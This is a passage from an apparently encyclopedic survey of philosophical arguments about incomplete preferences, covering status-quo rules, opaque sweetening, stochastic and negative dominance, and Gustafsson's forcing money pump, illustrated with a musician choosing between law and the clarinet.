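The economist Michael Mandler offered a simpler defence, that an agent can keep what she has unless someone offers her something she prefers. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (2004), he uses incomplete preferences to explain why people tend to keep what they already have. Behavioural economists usually explain this by assuming that a person's preferences change with her possessions. Mandler objects that this treats the same person with different possessions as different agents, and makes it impossible to judge whether a decision left her better or worse off. He instead keeps her preferences fixed but allows them to be incomplete.

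If the musician sticks to the status quo, she will pay at most $5,000 a year for an extra point of music, because that is what it is worth at her lowest rate. She will demand $20,000 to give up a point she already has, because that is what it is worth at her highest rate. Between those prices she neither buys nor sells. Mandler describes the same pattern for public goods in *Economics without Preferences*. People consistently say that a small increase in pollution would do far more harm than an equally small clean-up would do good.

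An observer who inferred preferences from these choices would find them intransitive. Suppose the musician has A−, the law job that pays $10,000 less, and refuses to swap it for the clarinet, B. The observer concludes that she likes A− at least as much as B. On another occasion she has the clarinet and refuses A, the law job at full salary, so the observer concludes that she likes B at least as much as A. By transitivity, she should like A− at least as much as A, but she would trade A− for A if offered. *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (Mandler 2005) argued that such intransitive choices can be rational. *The Rationality of Choice* (Mandler 2025) argues more generally that preferences can be incomplete if they are judgments about welfare and intransitive if they are choices, and that the agent does not have to end up worse off in either case.

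This is easy to prove in a simple setting where the agent holds one thing at a time, the offers don't depend on her earlier answers, and her strict preferences are transitive. She accepts an offer exactly when she prefers it to what she has, so she never ends up with something worse than something she held before. She also never ends up with something worse than an offer she refused. Suppose she refused X while holding H, and ends up with F. Then F is either H or something she prefers to H. If she preferred X to F, she would also have preferred X to H, and would have accepted it. So the rule protects her from Chang's pump without filling any gaps in her preferences.

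The rule works less well when accepting one offer leads to another. Suppose the agency reverses its terms. It first lets the musician trade the law job for the orchestra place, and then lets her trade the orchestra place for the law job with $10,000 a year added. If she made both trades, she would get A+, which she prefers to A. But because she has a gap between A and B, under the rule she must refuse the first trade, and she forgoes a certain gain of $10,000 a year.

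Foresight doesn't help her, because the rule also applies to her later choices. If she took the orchestra place, B would become her status quo, and she would keep it because she has a gap between B and A+. She can predict this, so she has no reason to expect the first swap to lead to A+. She would accept A+ if the agency offered it directly for A, but to get it in two steps she has to plan both swaps and keep to the plan, which is resolute choice. An agent who always sticks to the status quo therefore avoids paying for what she could have kept, but she may still follow a dominated plan, meaning one whose result she disprefers to the result of another available plan.

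The rule also applies only when there is a status quo. In the tree from the last section, an agent with no job yet could take A+ or go on to choose between A and B. If she goes on, she has neither A nor B, so the rule doesn't determine which she should take. Even when there is a status quo, it may be unclear what it is. A lawyer who has verbally accepted a transfer might count either her old post or her new one as the status quo. If the rule's verdict depends on which post she counts, someone who controls how the offer is presented can influence what she does.

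It is also unclear whether rationality requires the rule. Mandler defends it on practical grounds. He argues that agents who choose arbitrarily when they lack preferences between their options endanger the goals they do have, and that sticking to the status quo is the most obvious way to remove the danger. Handfield (2013), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, likewise calls the rule a reasonable heuristic. He uses it to resist Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels's claim that "better than" is intransitive. Some of the options in their examples may instead be incommensurable, and a person who keeps the status quo can avoid choosing badly among them.

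Gustafsson acknowledges that extra requirements of this kind, which don't conflict with an agent's preferences, might block a non-forcing pump. But the status quo rule is hard to reconcile with Decision-Tree Separability. Under the rule, the musician should keep whichever she has, the clarinet or the worse law job, although the two possible results are the same in both cases. If she doesn't care which she held first, the verdicts differ only because of how she got there. A defender can reply that the agent needs some way to settle gaps, and that this one is easy to follow. This seems a good reply to someone who predicts that losses will push agents to complete their preferences, but a weaker one to Gustafsson, who asks what the preferences themselves make it irrational to do.

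### Why the reading of a gap matters for transitivity

The difference between forcing and non-forcing pumps also affects the money-pump argument for Transitivity. If an agent violates Transitivity with X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z but not X ≿ Z, and her preferences must be complete, then she prefers Z to X. In the simplest case, her preferences are cyclic, and Gustafsson's offers of X−, Y and Z cost her a penny.

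If gaps are allowed, she may instead prefer X to Y and Y to Z but have a gap between X and Z. If she gets the same three offers, she may keep X or take Z at the last one, so she can't predict which she will do. Refusing every offer may get her X, which she prefers to both X− and Y. She has violated Transitivity, but her preferences don't require her to pay.

Small payments don't restore the argument either. If a dollar is added to one option, an indifferent agent can be required to take a step she might otherwise have refused, but an agent with a gap in her preferences may still refuse it.

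Indeterminate preferences don't protect the agent in this way, because every candidate ranking is complete. On any ranking that violates Transitivity, there is no gap at the last offer, so the pump still works. Gustafsson therefore concluded in 2016 that the argument for Transitivity works when preferences are indeterminate but not when they have gaps. This means the argument needs Completeness as a premise, and a pump that the agent can decline doesn't establish Completeness.

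## Gambles between incomparable outcomes (2010–2025)

An agent with incomplete preferences can also run into trouble in a single choice, if she doesn't know exactly what her options will bring. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but has no preference between A and B, between A and B+, or between A+ and B. Someone tosses a coin out of his sight, puts A in one box and B in the other depending on how it lands, and then adds a dollar to the right-hand box. If the plus sign stands for the dollar, either the left box holds A and the right holds B+, or the left holds B and the right holds A+.

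| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left | A | B |
| Right | B+ | A+ |

The right box offers a 50% chance of A+ and a 50% chance of B+, while the left box offers the same chances of the less valuable prizes A and B. But if the coin landed heads, Hare doesn't prefer B+ to A, and if it landed tails, he doesn't prefer A+ to B. So he knows in advance that the right box won't contain a prize he prefers to the one in the left. Philosophers call this puzzle "opaque sweetening", and they disagree about whether he may take the left box.

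Hare gives arguments for and against requiring the agent to take the right box. The dollar is a reason to take it, and the agent knows of no reason to take the left one instead. Hare also compares a game with only one box, which contains A or B depending on a coin toss. The agent can take this box with or without a dollar, and he obviously has to take the dollar. The chances are the same in both games, so if only the chances matter, he has to take the right box as well. Against the requirement, Hare argues that the agent would have no preference between the two boxes if he could look inside, and it seems odd to forbid him to defer to his better-informed self.

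### Prospectism and the statewise view

Hare cautiously favours a rule he calls prospectism. Under this rule, which is very close to Levi's, an agent may choose an option if and only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one coherent completion of her preferences. Suppose A is the musician's law career, B is the clarinet, and the sweetening is $10,000 a year, or one point of comfort. The right box then averages one point more than the left at every rate, so prospectism requires her to take it. She can do so without settling on a rate, so the puzzle gives her no reason to complete her preferences between the careers.

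The rival rule, deferentialism, permits either box. Lederman (2023) explains in *Of marbles and matchsticks* that the agent may use a different utility function for each way the world might be, once she has put the functions on a common scale. The musician can judge heads by a function that favours law and tails by one that favours the clarinet, which ranks the left box higher. Lederman objects that the rule also affects gambles whose outcomes are all comparable. Suppose Mira, who collects matchsticks and marbles, ranks two collections only if one has more of both. She can toss a coin to win a hundred matchsticks on heads and lose one on tails. Deferentialism lets her refuse, because she may give matchsticks almost no weight if the coin lands heads and almost all the weight if it lands tails.

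One can defend taking the left box without adopting deferentialism. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield, 2014) proposes a condition for any adequate theory, called Competitiveness. An action is competitive if, in every possible state of the world, its result is no worse than the result of any alternative. Competitiveness permits any such action, provided the choice doesn't affect how likely the states are. Both of Hare's boxes are competitive, so prospectism violates the condition.

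Bales and colleagues also reply to Hare's two arguments for taking the right box. Against the argument from reasons, they describe a charity that tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop. The charity adds a dollar to the right box and, if the coin lands heads, a suit to both boxes.

- Heads: the right box has the suit voucher, a suit and a dollar. The left has the casual voucher and a suit.
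- Tails: the right box has the casual voucher and a dollar. The left has the suit voucher.

The recipient vastly prefers the casual voucher with a suit to anything else, so he should take the left box. But counting the items separately would favour the right box, because both boxes give him the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right one has a dollar. So he can't count reasons item by item. This seems a good reply to the argument from reasons, but it doesn't refute prospectism, under which he compares whole prizes and should also take the left box.

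Bales and colleagues use a die in their reply to the one-box comparison. Suppose A goes in the single box if the die lands six, and B otherwise. The agent should still take the dollar. But if the same die decides whether A or B goes in the right box of the two-box game, prospectism no longer requires the right box. They think this shows that prospectism doesn't match the intuition behind it. A prospectist could reasonably welcome the result, because the left box now very probably contains A and the right box B, so the musician faces much the same choice between law and the clarinet as before.

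Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, defends a similar principle about value rather than preference. She assumes that some outcomes are on a par in Chang's sense, whatever anyone prefers. A donor must drive to one of two charities, which are on a par, but can't remember which is east and which is west. A traveller with a heavy suitcase is walking east. Driving east has a higher expected value on every function that represents the values, because the donor could offer him a lift. Schoenfield thinks the donor may still go west, because the donor is certain that going east wouldn't bring about a better outcome than going west. She argues that requiring the donor to go east would make a fetish of expected value, which matters only as a means to actual value. Lederman reports Ralf Bader's reply that the requirement to go east can be derived from the chances alone, without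 taking any averages.

*Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (Doody 2019) finds the analogy between Competitiveness and ordinary dominance weak. If an agent is indifferent between the results of two options in every state, the options are the same in every respect that matters to her. This isn't true if she has a gap between them in every state. But Doody has another objection to prospectism. Suppose the musician can open one of two envelopes, and three states of the world are equally likely.

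| Envelope | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Law + $2 | Clarinet | Law |
| Red | Law + $1 | Law + $3 | Clarinet + $1 |

The red envelope offers the same chances of prizes that are each a dollar better, so prospectism requires her to open it. But she doesn't prefer its contents in any state, and in state 1 she prefers the contents of the blue envelope. Doody thinks that knowing this gives her a compelling reason to open the blue one.

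That reason is hard to turn into a preference. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, consider an agent who always prefers an option that is never worse and sometimes better. In three equally likely states, gamble G₁ gives A+, B and A, gamble G₂ gives A, A+ and B, and gamble G₃ gives B, A and A+. The agent prefers G₁ to G₂ because G₁ is better in the first state, G₂ to G₃ because G₂ is better in the second, and G₃ to G₁ because G₃ is better in the third. Her preferences form a cycle, although all three gambles offer the same chances of the same prizes. Doody avoids the cycle by claiming only that the agent may choose an option that is never worse and sometimes better. Francis and Gustafsson reply that his reasons for permitting the choice are also reasons for preferring that option. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody shows that no decision theory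 for agents with gaps in their preferences can meet all of a handful of independently plausible constraints.

Peterson (2015), in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, shows that an agent can follow prospectism at every step and still end up with a certain loss that she foresaw from the start. He argues that we should reject any theory that allows this. Like Levi's rule, prospectism permits both of the musician's swaps in the last section if she takes them one at a time. But it doesn't require them, so a defender of gaps can blame prospectism rather than the gaps. Peterson notes that Espinoza would stop such money pumps with a bias towards the status quo.

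### The case for stochastic dominance

Francis and Gustafsson defend taking the right-hand box by appeal to Stochastic Dominance, a principle that doesn't mention utilities. It requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible prize, the first gives her at least as high a chance of something she likes at least as much, and for some prize a higher chance. They set this against Statewise Maximality, a principle about preferences that resembles Competitiveness. Under Statewise Maximality, it is rational for her not to prefer gamble G to gamble G′ if, in every state, it is rational for her not to prefer the result of G to the result of G′.

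They first criticize the idea that an agent may always defer to her better-informed self. Suppose one bet pays A+ on heads and A on tails, and another pays A on heads and A+ on tails. She should be indifferent between the bets now, even though she will prefer one of them once she sees how the coin landed. Or suppose she can bet on heads, bet on tails, or not bet. Her better-informed self would always prefer one of the bets to not betting, yet not betting can be the right choice. So anyone who defends deference has to explain why an agent should defer to her better-informed self's lack of preference in particular.

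Francis and Gustafsson argue that a gamble can be worth preferring even if it leads to no result worth preferring. Their argument looks at the considerations behind a gap. In their example, a person is torn between becoming a lawyer, which pays better, and becoming a poet, which is more fulfilling. If a coin toss decides which box holds which career, fulfilment favours the left box if the coin lands one way and favours the right box equally if it lands the other. Pay favours the right box overall because of the extra dollar, so nothing she cares about favours the left box overall.

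Their positive argument has three premises.

- Transitivity, applied to gambles.
- The Sure-Thing Principle: if two gambles have the same result in some states, she can ignore those states when she compares them.
- If X is at least as good as Y in every respect she cares about, she doesn't care which of two equally likely states brings X and which brings Y.

To apply them to the musician, let A be law, B the clarinet, and C a job that is worse than both for comfort and for music. The three states are equally likely.

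| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | C | B | A |
| G₃ | B | C | A |
| G₄ | B | A | C |

Each row differs from the one above it only by a swap of C with A or B. The third premise and the Sure-Thing Principle imply that the musician is indifferent between each row and the next, so Transitivity implies that she is indifferent between G₁ and G₄. Both give C in state 3, so she can ignore that state. She is therefore indifferent to swapping the prizes in a gamble that gives A in state 1 and B in state 2.

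The same reasoning applies to heads and tails in Hare's puzzle. The agent is indifferent between the left box and a box that contains B if the coin lands heads and A if it lands tails. The right box is better than that box however the coin lands, so she has to prefer the right box to the left one.

Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that the third premise is close to the conclusion. They reply that it covers only comparable prizes, and that someone who rejects it would have to give up almost all reasoning from chances. Transitivity is perhaps easier to resist. They admit that it may be less compelling if gaps in preference are rational, and Gustafsson's money-pump argument for it assumes Completeness.

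Even if the argument works, it doesn't support Completeness. An agent who prefers one gamble to another exactly when it has higher expected utility on all her utility functions will take the right box and still find A and B incomparable. She only has to give up the statewise view. She loses little by doing so, and may gain if she faces such gambles often. If the prizes add up over many rounds, the left and right boxes will yield nearly the same proportions of A and B, but the right box will also yield a dollar every time. With enough rounds, she will almost certainly prefer the total from the right boxes.

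### Negative Dominance

A harder problem for gaps comes from a principle in Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023): if an agent prefers one gamble to another, she prefers some possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second. For complete preferences this is hardly controversial, since it only rules out preferring one gamble to another when every prize of the second is at least as good as every prize of the first. Taking Hare's right box satisfies the principle, because the agent prefers A+ to A, even though they come up on different sides of the coin. But the musician violates it when she prefers a coin toss between law and the clarinet to teaching, since she prefers neither career to teaching.

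Lederman derives the conflict with Independence from Mira's collection. The pair (4, −2) means gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles. Mira has a gap between this trade and keeping what she has, (0, 0), and another between (−2, 4) and (0, 0). The Hard Game is a coin toss between the two trades. If she values each kind of object linearly and is neutral about risk, she is indifferent between a gamble and its average whenever the gamble's prizes differ only in matchsticks or only in marbles. The table shows three games that use a fair four-sided die.

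| Die | Die Roll | Improved Die Roll | Hard Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, −2) |
| 2 | (−4, 0) | (−4, 4) | (−2, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (−2, 4) |
| 4 | (0, −4) | (4, −4) | (4, −2) |

1. Mira is indifferent between keeping what she has and an even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks. The same goes for marbles. The Die Roll is an equal mixture of these two gambles, so by Independence she is indifferent between it and what she has.
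2. The Improved Die Roll gives her four more marbles on a 2 and four more matchsticks on a 4, so she prefers it to the Die Roll.
3. Rolls of 2 and 3 in the Improved Die Roll both give four marbles, and they average out at (−2, 4). Rolls of 1 and 4 both give four matchsticks, and average out at (4, −2). By Independence, she is indifferent between the Improved Die Roll and the Hard Game.
4. So she prefers the Hard Game to what she has, although she prefers neither of its prizes. This violates Negative Dominance.

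The same conflict arises with other numbers whenever an agent finds what she holds incomparable to each of two options but prefers the average of those options to what she holds. An agent who weighs two ends against each other imprecisely usually has such preferences.

A defender of gaps can give up Negative Dominance, as Francis and Gustafsson recommend. In their example, one job pays $160,000 with 35 days of vacation, and the alternative is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the certain job beats that average in both respects. Someone might well prefer the certain job to the gamble without preferring it to either package in the gamble.

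Lederman is less comfortable with this. If Mira could choose directly between keeping what she has and making either of the two trades, she might choose any of the three. It seems bizarre that she must accept the gamble when a coin toss determines which trade she gets, since she doesn't care about coin tosses in themselves. Levi's rule would remove the oddity because it rules out keeping what she has in the three-way choice, much as it ruled out teaching for the musician. Lederman finds this implausible, since Mira may keep what she has when only one of the trades is available.

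Mira could give up Independence instead. Lederman proves that a fairly strong theory without it is consistent. In this theory, Mira satisfies both Negative Dominance and Stochastic Dominance, and she values a gamble at the average value of its prizes whenever she can rank them all. But he has no explanation of why Independence should fail. People who reject it usually do so to allow for risk aversion, and Mira is risk-neutral. Gustafsson's money pump for Independence wouldn't show that she must keep it, because the argument assumes Completeness.

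Filling the gaps would let Mira keep both principles. Lederman takes this as some, but not strong, evidence for Completeness. He thinks a requirement to have complete preferences would be odd if value itself were incomplete. If Mira knows that neither (−2, 4) nor (0, 0) is better for her, that they aren't equally good, and that nothing else is at stake, it is unclear what reason anyone could give her to prefer either one. The salary example also suggests that giving up Negative Dominance isn't much of a loss, since it is easy to see what makes the plain offer attractive.

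### An argument about value

In *Share the Sugar* (2024), later renamed *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears use Negative Dominance to argue that value is complete. Their argument is about which lives are better for people and which outcomes are better overall, not about which of them an agent prefers.

They combine Negative Dominance with Personal Good, a weak ex ante Pareto principle that ranks lotteries by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. Under this principle, when everyone has the same chance of existing in two lotteries, one lottery is better overall if it gives some people a stochastically dominant prospect and everyone else an equally good one. Now suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and that a slightly better artist's life, artist+, is still incomparable with the banker's. One coin toss decides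 which lives two people will have.

| Person | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Artist | Banker | Artist+ | Banker |
| Ben | Banker | Artist | Artist | Banker |

Lottery 2 gives Ana a better prospect and leaves Ben's unchanged, so Personal Good implies that lottery 2 is better. But lottery 1 always produces one artist and one banker, while lottery 2 produces two artists or two bankers. If the lives are incomparable, these outcomes seem incomparable too, and a small improvement to one artist's life need not change that. Negative Dominance then implies that lottery 2 is not better.

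The argument also assumes that if two lives are incomparable, so are two outcomes that differ only in which of those lives one person has. It further assumes that incomparable outcomes remain incomparable after some small improvement or worsening, and that "better than" applies to the lotteries.

The same argument applies to several other kinds of value incompleteness. If nonexistence replaces the banker's life, it applies to views on which adding a person can make the world neither better nor worse nor equally good. If groups replace Ana and Ben, it applies to imprecise trade-offs between total welfare and equality. In that case, some differences between groups must produce incomparability whatever happens to everyone else. With further assumptions, Tarsney and colleagues extend completeness from outcomes to lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities.

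Some egalitarians reject Personal Good because it ignores whether people end up equal. Tarsney and colleagues think a defender of incomparability would more naturally give up Negative Dominance. They suggest a weaker replacement, on which one lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible completion, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Lottery 2 passes this test, because two artists with one improved life are better than one of each if the artist's life is at least as good as the banker's, and two bankers are better than one of each if it isn't. The replacement suits people who think incomparability is vagueness between complete rankings. Personal Good and the original Negative Dominance also conflict in certain infinite cases even if value is complete, which gives others some reason to doubt the pair.

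Even if value is complete, an agent's preferences need not be. Personal Good is attractive because Ana and Ben each have interests, but Lederman points out that the corresponding principle has less appeal for abstract dimensions of value, which aren't people. An agent might also have a preference gap between two of her own ends without holding any view about which is better. Mira, for example, can agree that value is complete and still have no preference between four matchsticks and two marbles. The argument therefore bears most directly on agents who justify their gaps by claiming that the options themselves are incomparable in value.

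## A money pump that forces the loss (2022)

The musician can decline Chang's pump without acting against any of her preferences, so it doesn't show that her preferences are irrational. In his 2022 book, Gustafsson tries to build a pump that she cannot rationally decline. He first argues that a rational agent would never enter Chang's pump, because it carries a risk of loss and offers nothing she prefers in return. He then designs a longer pump in which she pays because of the same caution.

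### Why entering the simple pump is irrational

In the simple pump, the musician can keep the law job (A) at node 1 or go on to node 2, where she chooses between the clarinet (B) and the law job at $10,000 less a year (A−). Suppose she goes on and takes A−. Gustafsson asks which of the two choices she should regret. The first was the mistake, because she turned down A, which she prefers to A−. She has nothing to regret at node 2, because she doesn't prefer the clarinet to A−.

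He also wants to show that going on is a mistake if she ends up with the clarinet. For this he uses four premises.

- The Irrationality of Single Sourings: the principle he credits to Broome, against passing up X for a choice between X− and Y and then taking X−.
- The Principle of Rational Decomposition: if a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
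- Decision-Tree Separability: only the options still within reach matter.
- The Principle of Future-Choice Independence: whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent in fact chooses later, though it may depend on what she expects to choose.

The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose the musician goes on at node 1 and is not irrational in any way. Then nothing is wrong with her beliefs or preferences.
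2. Consider what would be true if she took A− at node 2. Her beliefs and preferences up to that point would be the same, and by Future-Choice Independence there would still be nothing wrong with them.
3. By the first premise, her series of choices would be irrational. By Rational Decomposition, so would one of the two choices.
4. By Separability, it wouldn't be the second, because only A− and B remain at node 2 and she doesn't prefer B.
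5. So it would be the first. By Future-Choice Independence, going on at node 1 is then irrational whatever she chooses at node 2, which contradicts step 1.

Gustafsson calls the resulting principle Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. It applies to an agent who can take X now or go on to a choice between X− and Y. If she prefers X to X−, doesn't prefer Y to X−, and knows all this, rationality requires her to take X.

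He also proposes a broader rule, precautionary backward induction, though he considers the argument for it slightly less conclusive. The rule forbids an agent to accept a possible loss that comes with no possible gain. A result of an option is "allowed" if, after choosing that option, the agent could reach the result without making an irrational choice. It is irrational to choose one option over another if some allowed result of the first is less preferred than some allowed result of the second, and no allowed result of the first is preferred to any allowed result of the second.

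This gives a sophisticated agent a way to reason about later choices she can't predict. If she can take A+ now or choose between A and B later, she takes A+. The rule also improves on sticking to the status quo. When the agency offered to swap law for the clarinet, and then the clarinet for law plus $10,000, an agent attached to the status quo refused the first swap. A cautious agent accepts it, because it may lead to something she prefers to her present job and can't lead to anything she ranks below it.

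So a cautious musician escapes the simple pump without completing her preferences. But she can then never become a clarinettist in that pump, although maximality would let her choose the clarinet from a single menu of A, A− and B. This is no loss by her own standards, since she doesn't prefer the clarinet to law, but avoiding the pump seems an odd reason to become a lawyer.

### The dual-souring pump

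Caution doesn't help in a decision tree that Gustafsson takes from Hammond and calls the Dual-Souring Money Pump. The musician first goes left or right, then chooses a job.

| First choice | Jobs available afterwards |
|---|---|
| Left | Law less $10,000 (A−), or the clarinet (B) |
| Right | Law (A), or the clarinet less $10,000 (B−) |

Whichever way she goes, she may end up taking a job that she could have had with $10,000 a year more in pay if she had gone the other way. Precautionary backward induction permits her to go either way, because each way allows a result that she prefers less than one allowed by the other.

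Gustafsson still doesn't think this is a good scheme for exploiting her. If she starts with the law job, goes left and takes the clarinet, the agency has only exchanged one job for another and collected nothing. If she goes right and pays $10,000 for the clarinet, she has followed a dominated plan, but she hasn't paid for something she already had.

He admits that his task would be much easier if every dominated plan were a sign of irrationality, but some dominated plans are unavoidable for anyone who likes money. Suppose someone endlessly offers a person a little more money. She can stop at any point and keep what she has, but if she accepts every offer, she must return it all and pay a fee. Whenever she stops, she would have done better to stop later. She has to forgo some money, but she can avoid paying the fee.

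Gustafsson therefore relies on a narrower condition, the Principle of Unexploitability. An agent violates it if she follows a plan that leads to X−, although she prefers X and could have kept X by refusing every offer. She must also know the whole decision tree in advance, because losing to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality.

### The Precaution Money Pump

The next pump makes a cautious agent violate this principle. The musician starts with the law job at full salary, and the agency tells her it will make up to four offers in a fixed order. The process ends if she accepts one, and she keeps her job if she declines all four.

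| Node | If she accepts | Total with music at ½ | Total with music at 2 | If she declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law less $10,000 (A−) | 9 | 12 | Goes to node 2 |
| 2 | Law less $20,000 (A−−) | 8 | 11 | Goes to node 3 |
| 3 | Clarinet (B) | 7 | 19 | Goes to node 4 |
| 4 | Clarinet less $10,000 (B−) | 6 | 18 | Keeps law (A), with totals of 10 and 13 |

She has a gap between each version of the law job and each version of the clarinet job. Gustafsson works backwards from the last node.

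- At node 4, she has a gap between A and B−, so neither choice is irrational.
- At node 3, she can take B or go on to a choice between B− and A. She prefers B to B− and doesn't prefer A to B−, so precaution requires her to take B.
- At node 2, declining therefore means getting B. She has a gap between A−− and B, so neither choice is irrational.
- At node 1, she can take A− or go on to what is in effect a choice between A−− and B. She prefers A− to A−− and doesn't prefer B to A−−, so precaution requires her to take A−.

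She accepts the first offer and loses $10,000 a year, although she could have kept the law job at full salary by declining all four offers. The pump is forcing because rationality requires her to accept.

The agency could charge almost $30,000 a year at node 1 if it asked for slightly more at node 2, but still less than $30,000. At $30,000 she would prefer the clarinet to the reduced law job, so she would no longer be at risk of ending up with that job. Gustafsson also describes a ruinous version, in which the agent pays a large sum at the start to avoid a long run of such pumps with gradually smaller payments. It works if her incomparable options remain incomparable when the sums of money attached to them change slightly.

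Any completion of her preferences would protect her. If a point of music is worth less than one point of comfort to her, she declines all four offers and stays in law. If it is worth more, she declines the first two and takes the clarinet. She pays nothing in either case, so the pump gives her a reason to settle on an exchange rate, but not on any particular one.

The pump also differs from the one for cyclic preferences, where the agent could keep what she had only by refusing the last offer, against her preference. The musician could keep the law job without acting against any preference, because she prefers A to both A− and A−− and has a gap between A and each of the clarinet offers. Only the precaution principle rules this out. It requires her to take B at node 3 rather than risk B−, and because she can foresee this, it requires her to take A− at node 1 rather than risk A−−.

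### Trust in one's own rationality

The reasoning above predicts what the musician would do at nodes 3 and 4, although she might reach them only by choosing irrationally. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) answers this worry only for trees in which backward induction recommends ending the process at every node. The Precaution Money Pump isn't one of them, because the analysis allows her to decline at node 2 and continue to node 3.

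Gustafsson therefore gives a separate proof. A node is "safe" if the agent can reach it without choosing irrationally. He assumes only that when she is at a safe node, she remains rational and trusts herself to be rational at safe nodes.

1. Suppose nodes 2, 3 and 4 are all safe. At node 4 she might take either option, so precaution makes it irrational to decline at node 3. But then node 4 isn't safe, which contradicts the supposition.
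2. Suppose nodes 2 and 3 are safe. By step 1, node 4 is not, so it must be irrational to decline at node 3, and she would take the clarinet there. At node 2 she might then take either A−− or the clarinet, so precaution makes it irrational to decline at node 1. But then node 2 isn't safe.
3. Suppose node 2 is safe. By step 2, node 3 is not, so it must be irrational to decline at node 2, and she would take A−− there. Declining at node 1 then means getting A−−, and she prefers A−. So it is irrational to decline at node 1, and node 2 isn't safe after all.

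Since node 2 is not safe, declining the first offer is irrational. The proof does not depend on predicting what she would do after an irrational choice.

### What the argument assumes

The conclusion that the musician's preferences are irrational isn't a theorem. *There are no coherence theorems*, a forum post about such arguments and AI, notes that one can prove a theorem without substantive assumptions, whereas money-pump arguments always need some, and these may be false. Gustafsson lists ten for his argument, with asterisks marking the ones it relies on most.

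| Premise | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Backward induction | The agent takes her predicted later choices into account, at nodes she can reach without irrationality. |
| Principle of Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. |
| Weak Insensitivity to Souring | A gap survives some small worsening of at least one of the options. |
| Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity* | If a gap survives a worsening of one option, it also survives some worsening of the other. |
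| Decision-Tree Separability* | Only what the agent can still reach matters to what she should choose now. |
| Irrationality of Single Sourings* | It is irrational to pass up an option and then take a worse version of it. |
| Principle of Rational Decomposition* | An irrational series contains an irrational choice, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences are irrational. |
| Principle of Future-Choice Independence | What the agent in fact does later can't make her present choice rational or irrational. |
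| Possibility of the pump | An agent with these preferences could face these offers. |
| Principle of Preferential Invulnerability* | If preferences would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. |

Precaution isn't on the list because he derives it. Anyone who finds it obvious can assume it directly and drop the Irrationality of Single Sourings, Rational Decomposition and Future-Choice Independence.

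Symmetry matters because the agency has to worsen both jobs. Suppose the musician's gap survived a pay cut in law, but she preferred law to the clarinet as soon as the clarinet's salary fell. She would then keep the law job at node 4, so declining the first offer could lead only to A or B, and she would decline it. If instead her gap survived only a worse clarinet job, she would prefer the clarinet to A−, and again she would decline. The musician satisfies Symmetry, but the premise is less secure for other gaps. For example, someone might be unable to compare existing with never having existed, and it isn't clear what a slightly worse version of never having existed would be. Gustafsson sets this case aside because never having existed isn't a possible result of any decision a person could face.

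Even if an agent cares only about things that come in whole units, like Mira's marbles, the agency can make the fee small enough by charging a small chance of losing one marble.

The argument uses separability twice. The derivation of precaution needs it to show that the second choice is not irrational, and it keeps both options permissible at node 4. If having just turned down the clarinet counted against taking it at a lower salary, she would choose the law job at node 4. She would then not have to take the clarinet at node 3, and the pump would fail.

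The Irrationality of Single Sourings is a stronger premise than it first appears. At node 3, the argument needs the musician to be irrational if she declines the clarinet and then accepts it with $10,000 less. But she started with the law job and never had the clarinet, so her plan would be dominated, but she wouldn't be paying for something she could have kept. Gustafsson states the premise broadly enough to cover such cases, though he has also said that a dominated plan isn't always a sign of irrationality. He can reply that his example of unavoidable dominated plans involves infinitely many offers, whereas this premise covers only two choices. Even so, a critic who thinks that only exploitation matters could accept the Principle of Unexploitability and reject the argument at node 3.

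Gustafsson uses Rational Decomposition and Preferential Invulnerability to argue from a bad series of choices to irrational preferences. In the simple pump, he can attribute the loss to the musician's first choice, so he doesn't need to fault her preferences. In the longer pump, precaution requires the choice that costs her money. If her preferences were rational, that choice would be both irrational, because she pays for what she could have kept, and rationally required. He concludes that her preferences are irrational, and Preferential Invulnerability extends this conclusion to people who will never meet the agency.

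One might object that keeping the law job wasn't available to her at node 1, because she couldn't at that point make herself decline the later offers. Gustafsson considers this objection for cyclic preferences and answers that the agent's own preferences prevent her from securing the better result. This answer is less convincing for gaps, because the musician's preferences don't oppose any step towards the law job. Her preferences and the precaution principle together prevent her from securing it, so a defender of gaps can blame the principle.

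The possibility premise is also substantial, as Gustafsson acknowledges, because some outcomes may not be able to occur in the required order. Raz's example of companionship may be one such case, because someone who considers a series of trades for money may no longer have what she started with. Gustafsson limits this objection by counting two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. So the musician can't avoid the money pump just by describing her job as "law after declining three offers", unless she may rationally care about that history.

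### An agent who knows how she will break ties

The precaution principle is least convincing for an agent who is certain what she will do when she has a gap. Suppose the musician always picks the option with more music in such cases, and knows this. If she goes on at node 1 of the simple pump, she will then get the clarinet. She runs no risk of ending up with A−, but the principle still requires her to keep the law job.

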